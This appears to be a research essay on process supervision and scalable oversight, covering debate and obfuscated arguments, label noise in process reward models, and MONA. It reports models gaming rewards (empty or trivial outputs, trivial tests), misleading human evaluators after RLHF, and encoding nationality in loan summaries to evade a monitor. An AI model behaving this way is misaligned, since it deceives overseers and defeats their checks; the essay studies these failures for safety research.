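At 100 steps, the reviewer rejects more than 95 percent of sound solutions. But 83 percent of the solutions that pass are still sound, because each extra sound step reduces the chance of passing by the same proportion for sound and flawed solutions. False alarms therefore discard good solutions but have little effect on how trustworthy the passing ones are. Eliminating false alarms would still leave the share at 83 percent, while raising the catch rate from 80 to 95 percent would bring it to about 95 percent.

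Realistically, though, a 100-step solution is more likely to contain a flaw than a 20-step one. If each step has a 3.4 percent chance of being flawed, half of the 20-step solutions are sound, but only about 3 percent of the 100-step solutions are. On that assumption, only about 3 in 1,000 of the long solutions pass, and fewer than half of those are sound.

All of this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes on different steps are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose the reviewer misunderstands one solution in ten and wrongly flags 30 percent of its steps, but never raises a false alarm elsewhere. The average false-alarm rate is still 3 percent, but about 90 percent of sound solutions now pass at either length. Dependence can also make matters worse. Requiring approval from a second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share of approved solutions that are sound from 83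 to 96 percent if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, but would add nothing if they overlooked the same flaws. The 80 percent detection rate is also an average over all kinds of flaws, and training on reviewers' verdicts can select for the kinds they miss.

### Obfuscated arguments

The reviewer in this calculation can read every step, but AI safety researchers have also hoped to supervise arguments far too long for a person to read in full. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They break the disputed claim into subclaims, pick one they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide. The judge sees one path through the argument and trusts the rest, on the grounds that an honest debater who knew of a flaw elsewhere would have challenged that part instead.

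Barnes and Christiano tested this with people in both roles. The debaters knew physics, and the judges were online workers who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question. The team found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to block them. For example, they introduced a form of cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of a term. An AI debater's opponent may question a copy of it saved when it made a statement, before the debate had shown which meaning would help it. People can't be copied, so one workaround was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The team also let debaters dispute whether a set of true claims supported the answer.

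They found no rule that prevented what they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which one step was fatally wrong. The honest debater knew the answer was false but could not find that step.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody can feasibly find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Splitting each range again produces more claims with the same difficulty.

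A method from formal logic shows how general this is. Someone defending a false claim F can pick a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can say which. Each assertion can be split in two again the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false. An expert who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can honestly say only that each assertion has about a 0.1 percent chance of being the false one, which is well calibrated but gives the judge almost nothing to act on.

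The trick works only if a few flawed steps are enough to make the argument fail, the argument is too long to search, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent should be able to point to a flaw in the honest argument if it had one. This last condition matters because a dishonest critic can also say that a long, sound argument surely contains a mistake but that they can't locate it. Any single step the judge checks is correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

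Spot checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, a judge who recognizes the flaw on sight has a 5 percent chance of finding it by reading 50 steps at random, and must read 900 for a 90 percent chance. The reviewer from the earlier calculation, reading all 1,000 steps, would wrongly flag about 30 sound ones and might miss the flawed one, so their list of objections would be nearly the same if the whole argument were sound.

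Process supervision is less exposed to this problem than debate, because labelers normally read every step up to the first error. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need a clever debate. The debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go over them, which is close to what a PRM does. This helps only if the argument is short enough to write out and a person can recognize the flaw by reading it. In the primes example, reading the false step isn't enough, because checking it requires searching for a factor.

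It is uncertain how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. Barnes and Christiano say they could construct one for every physics question they studied, but Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and judged that a practiced debater could produce them in general. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Geoffrey Irving, who came up with debate, wrote in a 2025 comment that he thinks the experiments since then have been too small to detect the problem. The logical recipe leaves little doubt that such arguments exist, but nobody has established whether training would lead models to write them.

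### Structured proofs and smaller steps

One response is to make an argument's structure explicit. In a structured proof, each step has a number and lists the earlier steps and assumptions it uses, and long steps have proofs of their own underneath. A reviewer can then see what depends on a faulty step, and can more easily notice an unstated assumption because the author has to list what each step relies on. But a reviewer will see a missing case only if the author has to include a step claiming that the list of cases is complete. In the options example, that step would be "the price must either rise a lot or fall a lot", and most reviewers would reject it.

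Proof assistants such as Lean go further. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference and how the inferences fit together. Within mathematics, this makes the composition premise true again, though a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Forecasts, policy advice and most scientific arguments are much harder to write in a formal language.

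Another response is to divide the reasoning into smaller steps, each easier to judge. This is worth doing when error rates fall at least as fast as the number of steps rises. If the reviewer in the earlier calculation splits 20 steps into 40 and still raises false alarms 3 percent of the time, the share of sound solutions that pass falls from 54 to 30 percent. If the false alarm rate halves, the share stays at about 54 percent. If the reviewer also catches 90 percent of flaws instead of 80, about 91 percent of passing solutions are sound, again supposing that half have one flaw. Using smaller steps does not help reviewers find faults that lie between steps, and it creates more places for such faults to occur.

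Breaking an argument into smaller steps may also produce too many steps to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts people can't judge. In principle, the system could expand each shortcut into steps that people can judge, but the full argument might become too long for even the AI to write. If the AI can write it all out, very little human effort is needed, because a second AI points to a step it says is wrong and a person judges only that step. If the first AI expands only the disputed parts to save effort, the second AI has to know which shortcut hides the mistake, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

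### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities differ from its previous one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

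In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 assertions, the estimator can judge at the start that the main claim is false and that exactly one of the two supporting assertions is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. These judgments are consistent with each other, and the estimator can make them without locating the error. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to identify which assertion the estimator has misjudged, and it lacks that information too. The proof shows that for any fixed prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. This estimator needs not too much more computation than the prover, but the amount grows quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims at a time.

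The price is an assumption called *stability*, which limits how much the conclusion may depend on small errors in the subclaims. Suppose someone replaces the true answers to the subclaims with random ones, in which each answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$ and every way of doing this,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

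Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favorable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion certainly changes, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all 20 of its subclaims is much more fragile. If one subclaim picked at random is wrong, the argument certainly fails, although each subclaim is wrong with probability only 1/20, so $\rho$ is 20.

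An honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels at which claims split. A prover who is right on only 60 percent of questions can expect at most about 60 percent of that. With a large $\rho$ or many levels, both payoffs are tiny, and telling them apart in training takes roughly $\rho^d$ debates. For a 1,024-step proof that splits in two at each of ten levels, with every step necessary, that is about 1,024 debates, one for each step. So for strict proofs the protocol saves little work compared with checking steps at random. The paper suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

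Experts missed a flaw in an earlier version of the theorem itself. The main result in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used the probabilities of subclaims conditional on one another, when it needed the probability of each subclaim alone. The current version's last three authors found and fixed the mistake. A reader who checked later steps of the proof against the original definition might well have found nothing wrong with them.

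When an argument is unstable, the protocol gives the prover a low payoff, even for a true claim, without determining whether the argument is sound. The protocol therefore avoids rewarding false answers even without the stability assumption, but it needs the assumption to be useful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes the absence of obfuscated arguments one of the requirements for trusting a system trained by debate, and relies on stability to meet it.

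Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post presenting this work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the mathematics, but did not think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break arguments into parts. The original problem was telling certain sound arguments from obfuscated ones that look just like them. One can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also rejects the sound ones. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. The current abstract says that the protocol "mitigates" the problem.

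This criticism seems right about what the theorem shows, but it leaves open how much is lost. If most true claims worth supervising have a short, stable argument, rejecting unstable arguments does little harm. Barnes thinks this is possible, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that enough independent evidence for the basic claims makes a stable argument possible, but add that somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Three newspaper reports that agree may all be copied from the same press release, and a reader can't discover that by checking each report for accuracy.

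### Wentworth's objection to dividing problems

Proposals like these assume that people or AI systems can divide a hard problem into manageable parts. This general approach is called *factored cognition*, which LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* page describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that people are bad at dividing up problems in general, and cites the record of human organizations as evidence. He accepts that competitive markets and production lines divide work well, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. But a method that repeatedly divides problems needs nearly all of the resulting subproblems to be divisible, and he thinks a single one that isn't can make the whole attempt fail.

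Some critics replied that groups accomplish things no individual could, often because different people work on different parts, even if each additional person contributes less than the last. Wei Dai replied that economists' explanations of why organizations are inefficient mostly depend on their members having different interests, which copies of a single person or model would not have. So the failures of companies may be poor evidence about a team of copies.

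Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of around 20 people who largely shared a goal, and they had coordination problems anyway. They lacked information about which work was valuable and what it cost. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed that each person would pay the others a fixed price per unit of infection risk. Even with shared interests, they had not known how much a canceled visit mattered to somebody else.

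He also worries about which messages get passed on in a large team. If one member ignores the assigned question and reports that the person in charge urgently needs to know something else, others may pass the message on because it is gripping, whether or not it is true. One suggested remedy was to test answers by experiment wherever possible, to catch persuasive mistakes along the way. This is reasonable for laboratory work but less so for a thirty-year forecast.

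Most process supervision so far has avoided much of this, because one model writes the whole solution and one person can read it. The objection becomes relevant when a solution is so long that several people each review a part. Someone then has to check that the parts fit together, for instance that "the iceberg" means the same thing in the first and third reviewers' sections, and that person needs to understand much of the argument.

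## How training responds to mistakes in human step labels

Some step labels will be wrong however a team organizes its reviewing. The harm they do depends on how many there are and on whether different people make the same mistakes.

### Random and shared mistakes

If three labelers each judge steps correctly 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is correct about 90 percent of the time. With five labelers, it is correct about 94 percent of the time. A process reward model (PRM) gets some of the same benefit even if only one person labels each step, because it learns from many similar steps and mistakes without a pattern are hard to learn.

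Now suppose every labeler misjudges the same one step in ten and is right about 89 percent of the rest. Each labeler is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 87 percent of the time, and adding more labelers can't raise that above 90 percent. Shared mistakes also make the labels look more accurate than they are. Two labelers who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of steps if their mistakes are unrelated, and on every step if their mistakes are identical. A team that picks labelers by how well they agree could therefore end up with labelers who share mistakes, which are the more harmful kind.

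When labelers make the same mistake, something in the text usually causes it, such as a false formula that looks familiar, so a process reward model (PRM) can learn to repeat the mistake.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) contains a calculation of what purely random mistakes do. Suppose each label is flipped with probability $\eta$, below one half, and let $q$ be the probability that a step of a given kind is correct. Once the PRM has learned $q$, single labels still push it up or down, and the average squared size of the push is proportional to

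$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

If a model correctly predicts that a kind of step is sound with probability $q$, the average squared gap between its prediction and an accurate label is $q(1-q)$. For steps that are correct 95 percent of the time, this is about 0.05, but it rises to 0.21 if a fifth of the labels are randomly flipped. For steps that are correct half the time, it is 0.25 either way. Random mistakes therefore disturb training most on steps that should have been easy to predict. If a fraction $\eta$ of labels are flipped, the average difference between the labels of sound and flawed steps is also multiplied by $1-2\eta$. More data can make up for this, with roughly 2.8 times as many labels needed if 20 percent are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40 percent are.

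Researchers have also tried to make training less sensitive to bad labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a PRM rescores the steps it was trained on, the training program revises labels that conflict with the PRM's confidence, and the cycle repeats. *FreePRM* (2025) lets the PRM assign doubtful steps to a third option, called a buffer, besides "right" and "wrong". Both methods target labels that programs generate, but a team could also use them on human labels, where they would probably help with careless slips. They would not help with mistakes that labelers share, because the PRM learns those mistakes and its predictions match the wrong labels. If nine labelers accept a familiar-looking but false formula and a tenth rejects it, the first method might well overwrite the only accurate label.

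### Why blind spots matter more on hard problems

Suppose 5 percent of a model's solutions contain a flaw that judges always miss. The judges catch every other flaw and never reject a sound solution. If 60 percent of the solutions are sound, the judges accept 65 in every 100, and about 8 percent of those are flawed. If the problems are so hard that only 5 percent of the solutions are sound, the judges accept 10 in every 100, and half of those are flawed. In both cases, the judges assess 95 percent of the solutions correctly.

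The 5 percent would probably not stay fixed. Judges have more to overlook in harder problems, and the experts who labeled *ProcessBench* agreed less as difficulty rose. On the other hand, a better model writes a larger share of sound solutions to the same problems, so an accepted solution is more likely to be sound, at least until the model's developers move on to harder problems.

Adding judges who miss the same mistakes doesn't help, but a different kind of check might, such as running a program or an experiment. OpenAI's practice of sending labelers convincing wrong solutions also helps, but only with flaws that the labelers can see once they look.

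### Selecting and training for high scores

When developers use a PRM to pick the best of many solutions, they also favor flawed solutions that it scores too highly. Suppose 1 percent of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, and 0.1 percent contain a flaw that the PRM scores even higher than sound reasoning. The top-scoring solution is sound about 9 percent of the time when chosen from 10 solutions and about 57 percent when chosen from 100. With 1,000 solutions, this falls to 37 percent, because a sample that large will probably include at least one of the rare flawed solutions. This is called *over-optimization*, where selecting harder on an imperfect score eventually makes the results worse. In OpenAI's main test, the PRM's advantage kept growing with the number of solutions, so flaws of this kind were probably rare there.

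A *beam search* extends only the few partial solutions that score highest after each step, so scoring errors can affect the result before any solution is complete. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes cases in which logically flawed steps got high scores during such a search. A flawed step that scores well can displace sound alternatives, and the search doesn't return to them.

Reinforcement learning can also turn a flaw that appears in one solution in a thousand into a common one if the model gets a high reward each time the flaw appears.

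In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with human labels. They trained a PRM on *PRM800K* and used its scores as rewards to train several models on about 8,000 competition problems. They first added up the rewards of the steps, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Training collapsed after 25 updates. The PRM had scored steps that planned a solution higher than steps that tried to carry it out, some of which were wrong, so the model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. After 80 updates, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training.

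The team then let the worst step determine the value of a solution. Training stayed stable for over 200 updates, and the best saved version did about as well as a model trained on the answer key. The paper reports average scores of 49.3 percent for the PRM-trained model and 48.3 percent for the answer-key model, but its five scores for the PRM-trained model also average 48.3. On one benchmark, the models trained with the PRM needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy. These results are evidence that human step labels can be useful as a reward, though picking the best saved version requires an answer key.

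At update 270, the reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. Models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening scored well even if no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. When they also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3 percent, although most of that gain came from a single benchmark.

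Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar failures with two published PRMs. They trained a small model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. With a PRM called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With a PRM from the Qwen family, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates, accuracy fell to zero, and the model wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

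That sentence contains no error, so training a PRM to find the first error doesn't teach it to reject the sentence. Some reward formulas make the problem worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. Adding these rewards penalizes long solutions, as multiplying step scores does, so thirty useful steps at 0.98 each get a total of −0.61, while one empty sentence at 0.99 gets −0.01.

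Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork had been rewarding by rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Rewording had made almost no difference to the scores of ordinary solutions, but it lowered the trained model's average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but little of it can have come from better mathematics, because accuracy hardly changed. The model could solve almost none of these problems before training, so there was very little sound work to reward.

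A PRM can recognize many errors in ordinary solutions and still fail when training produces text unlike anything it learned from. Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent text and do not verify reasoning seems too strong. In their own tests, changing the numbers in a problem while leaving the solution alone lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 on average, although the text was as fluent as before. Training with Cheng and colleagues' PRM also improved a model for a few hundred updates.

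These failures don't show that labelers misjudge mathematics. Anyone would reject "Happy Birthday" as a solution, and OpenAI's labelers would have rated a bare opening line neutral at best. Developers can also notice such failures easily. A flaw that the labelers miss would be harder to discover, because the solutions would look fine to the people checking the results.

### Training on human approval

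*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this second kind of failure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well with a reward model that imitates people's ratings. The researchers asked people to judge work that a model produced before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had access to the text and three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The training barely changed how often the model was right.

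| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

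The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The programming task comes closest to the blind-spot calculation. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The trained model wrote faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests, which were not used in training. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the untrained model's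 programs, so the evaluators' extra errors were not due to less effort.

The reading results have not held up as well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the text that the questions were about. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model in training could hardly have learned to answer correctly more often, because it received only a short extract that, by GPT-4o's estimate, lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions.

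Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment with general chatbot preferences, using the full texts, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reading version. In programming, the training setup had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the programming result.

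In a reply included there, Wen's team defends the setup as realistic. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, since people often approve claims they can't check. But the paper had presented the setup as ordinary training without mentioning the missing text. The reading figures are therefore a poor guide to normal training. The programming figures are better evidence, although their reward only simulated human checking. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

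All of Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged whole outputs, so the study doesn't test step labels directly. The team suggests studying whether more detailed feedback would make evaluators harder to fool. It might in the reading task, where some arguments relied on invented quotations that a person with more than three minutes could look up line by line. It would probably help less with a program that fails only on unusual inputs, because each line can look reasonable.

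### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

Even when humans label every step correctly, they are judging text, and Byrnes objects that the text of a step doesn't show the thinking that came before it. In one of his examples, an AI designing a cheaper lidar proposes to spend $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. An auditor can judge whether the purchase is sensible, but can't tell whether the AI is really unsure or gave that reason because proposals with such reasons get good ratings.

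Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, answers that his version of process supervision was never meant to guarantee that no dangerous reasoning happens between steps. He hopes only that a system may not develop unintended behavior, even when it has the opportunity, if training doesn't specifically reinforce that behavior. He thus gives up the correspondence premise and makes a weaker claim. His reply works fairly well for the purchase, which gets a good rating only if it looks sensible before anyone makes it, but less well for the stated reason, because a false report of uncertainty gets the same reward as a true one.

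Korbak and colleagues instead reply that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the written text. This is partly testable, because researchers can change something that might affect the answer and see whether the written reasoning reflects it. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the prompt mentions that a professor favors C. If its derivation never mentions the professor, it leaves out a cause of the answer, even if every line is correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on such hints without disclosing it proportionally more often.

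The survey also describes FUR, a method for testing individual steps. Researchers remove the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and check whether the model's prediction changes. If it doesn't, the step may have contributed little, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. The survey cites an analysis of models trained with process supervision that found "convincing but disconnected" steps, which the reward model scored as logically sound but which played no part in producing the final answer. A labeler who is asked only whether each step is correct could approve all of them.

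So correspondence can fail, including in models trained on step-level feedback, but these results don't establish how often it fails on hard problems. A model that takes an answer from a hint doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, so the results with hints don't settle whether Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard problems is correct.

### Why developers may avoid grading the chain of thought

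In 2023, OpenAI presented process supervision as a way to reward an aligned chain of thought. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company says that its graders do not see the chain of thought in training. The general reason for such a policy, given by Korbak and colleagues, is that written reasoning is better evidence of what a model is doing if training doesn't reward it directly. Similarly, if a hospital paid surgeons for well-written operating notes, the notes would probably become clearer, but investigators would have less reason to trust them after an accident.

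The two practices can apply to different texts, which reduces the conflict between them. In the 2023 study, the solution that labelers read was also the model's chain of thought. Many current models first write long working and then a separate answer for the user. Developers can reward the steps of a proof in that answer and leave the working ungraded. Labelers then judge whether the proof is sound, without assuming that it records how the model found it. That is enough for a mathematician who wants a proof, but it doesn't support the claim that training has made the model's reasoning safer.

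Developers who leave the working ungraded lose some of the detailed feedback that made step labels attractive. If a model makes a mistake halfway through thousands of lines of working, a label on the final proof may not show where it occurred. Developers can still use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, since that doesn't train the model that wrote them.

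## Judging steps in open-ended tasks

Labelers in most of the studies so far could compare a solution with a known answer. Someone who rates an AI system's business plan or policy advice usually has no such answer, and has to judge more than whether each step is true. Suppose a system that screens job applicants writes that a candidate left two jobs within a year. That could be true but irrelevant to the job, or relevant but unfair to hold against her if both employers went bankrupt. Two careful labelers may rate the step differently because they weigh relevance and fairness differently. A majority vote reduces random mistakes, but when labelers disagree about fairness, it only shows which opinion is more common.

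### Approving decisions in advance

In its essay on process supervision, Ought gives the example of an AI adviser that recommends trades, product launches and hires. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it favors decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before anyone acts on them, and the supervisor has AI tools for examining each proposal thoroughly.

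Judging decisions before their results are known has an advantage when decisions are few and luck matters. Suppose a product launch has a 60 percent chance of earning $5 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $2 million. It earns $2.2 million on average, so it is a good decision, but training on returns penalizes an adviser for recommending it 40 percent of the time. Such bad luck averages out over thousands of trades but not over three launches a year. A supervisor who approves the launch in advance gives the right feedback every time, and doesn't need to know the odds exactly, because the launch is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 29 percent. But a supervisor who puts the chance at 20 percent will reject every launch of this kind, so no results will come in to correct the mistake.

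Ought also describes a compromise, in which the adviser imitates choices that people made in advance but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to decide between actions that look about equally good. The predictor adds information that the supervisor lacks, but it also brings back some of the danger of training on outcomes. That danger grows with the number of candidates. A predictor that picks from three approved plans can't do much harm, but one that picks from thousands may well select a plan with a flaw that the supervisor overlooked.

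### MONA's training rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed approval in advance into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each action for the reward it brings now plus all the rewards it makes possible later. With MONA, the system learns to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes only

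$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards for later steps don't count toward earlier ones. The system can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer sees why each step of it is useful.

Imagine that the business adviser first sets the targets for a launch and then runs it. The overseer gives demanding targets a reward of 0.7, and the launch then scores 0.6 against them. Vague targets get only 0.5, but the launch scores 1.0 because almost any result meets them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the adviser learns to set vague targets because their total reward is higher, at 1.5 rather than 1.3. Under MONA, the later score doesn't count towards the choice of targets, so the adviser learns to set demanding ones. This works as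 long as the overseer rates vague targets lower, even without realizing that they make the later score meaningless.

Setting vague targets so they are easy to meet is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes at least two steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In their experiments, systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned such tricks even though they received the same step ratings as systems trained with MONA. So rating steps is not enough to prevent this if training also rewards a step for the scores that come after it.

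### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. A second language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem, and this grade counted a tenth as much as passing the tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same expected output, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. Over ten training runs of each method, it earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to program badly at first so that training could improve it.

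The second experiment concerned fairness. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so using nationality made decisions more accurate but unfair. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

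Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the same application described her as English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". A person who read only one of these summaries would have little reason to suspect that it encoded her nationality. The monitor missed it too, since its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, and their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities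 didn't change its accuracy.

The monitor probably did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still left it out. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game once it detects a box in the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers let it count rewards from further ahead, it learned to block the camera. They computed the overseer's approval from a known good strategy and then added random errors. With large errors, the agent had to look several steps ahead to manage the task at all, though in some settings it still got good results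 without cheating.

A further experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers had expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The models tried ways to collude but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA's rule removes an incentive to cheat over several steps. However, they don't test whether people can supply the approval the rule requires, because the ratings came from language models or a formula. The programming experiment also didn't require much foresight from its grader. Trivial tests could get as good a grade as thorough ones, so MONA helped by ignoring the later reward, not because anyone had recognized which tests would be useful.

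### What the overseer has to know

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer's estimate equals the reward that the best possible continuation would earn on average. They also prove that if the estimate equals what a particular expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert. A human supervisor's estimate may be worse than either, and the proofs don't cover that case.

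The researchers say the safest way for an overseer to form an estimate is to work out how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that help with that plan. This is restrictive, so the researchers expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what the system does next. They reason that evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out, which is a version of the ease premise. The overseer could also ask a research team or set up a prediction market. But in the loan experiment, traders who spotted the hidden nationality would have predicted a high score, and the overseer would then have unknowingly rewarded the trick.

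Waiting to see how a step turns out undermines the method, even though it would seem to make the overseer's job easier. The researchers tried rating each loan summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, and the cheating came back. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action *seems* good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. MONA depends heavily on the premise that the overseer can judge steps reliably, because it gives up the feedback that could show those judgments are wrong.

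MONA also doesn't stop a system from fooling the overseer within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that just listed the expected outputs of its tests. A business adviser could make a poor proposal sound promising. The researchers note that letting a system argue for its actions makes such cheating more likely. They recommend making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but no larger. For a hiring decision, that might mean approving the shortlist and the interview questions separately.

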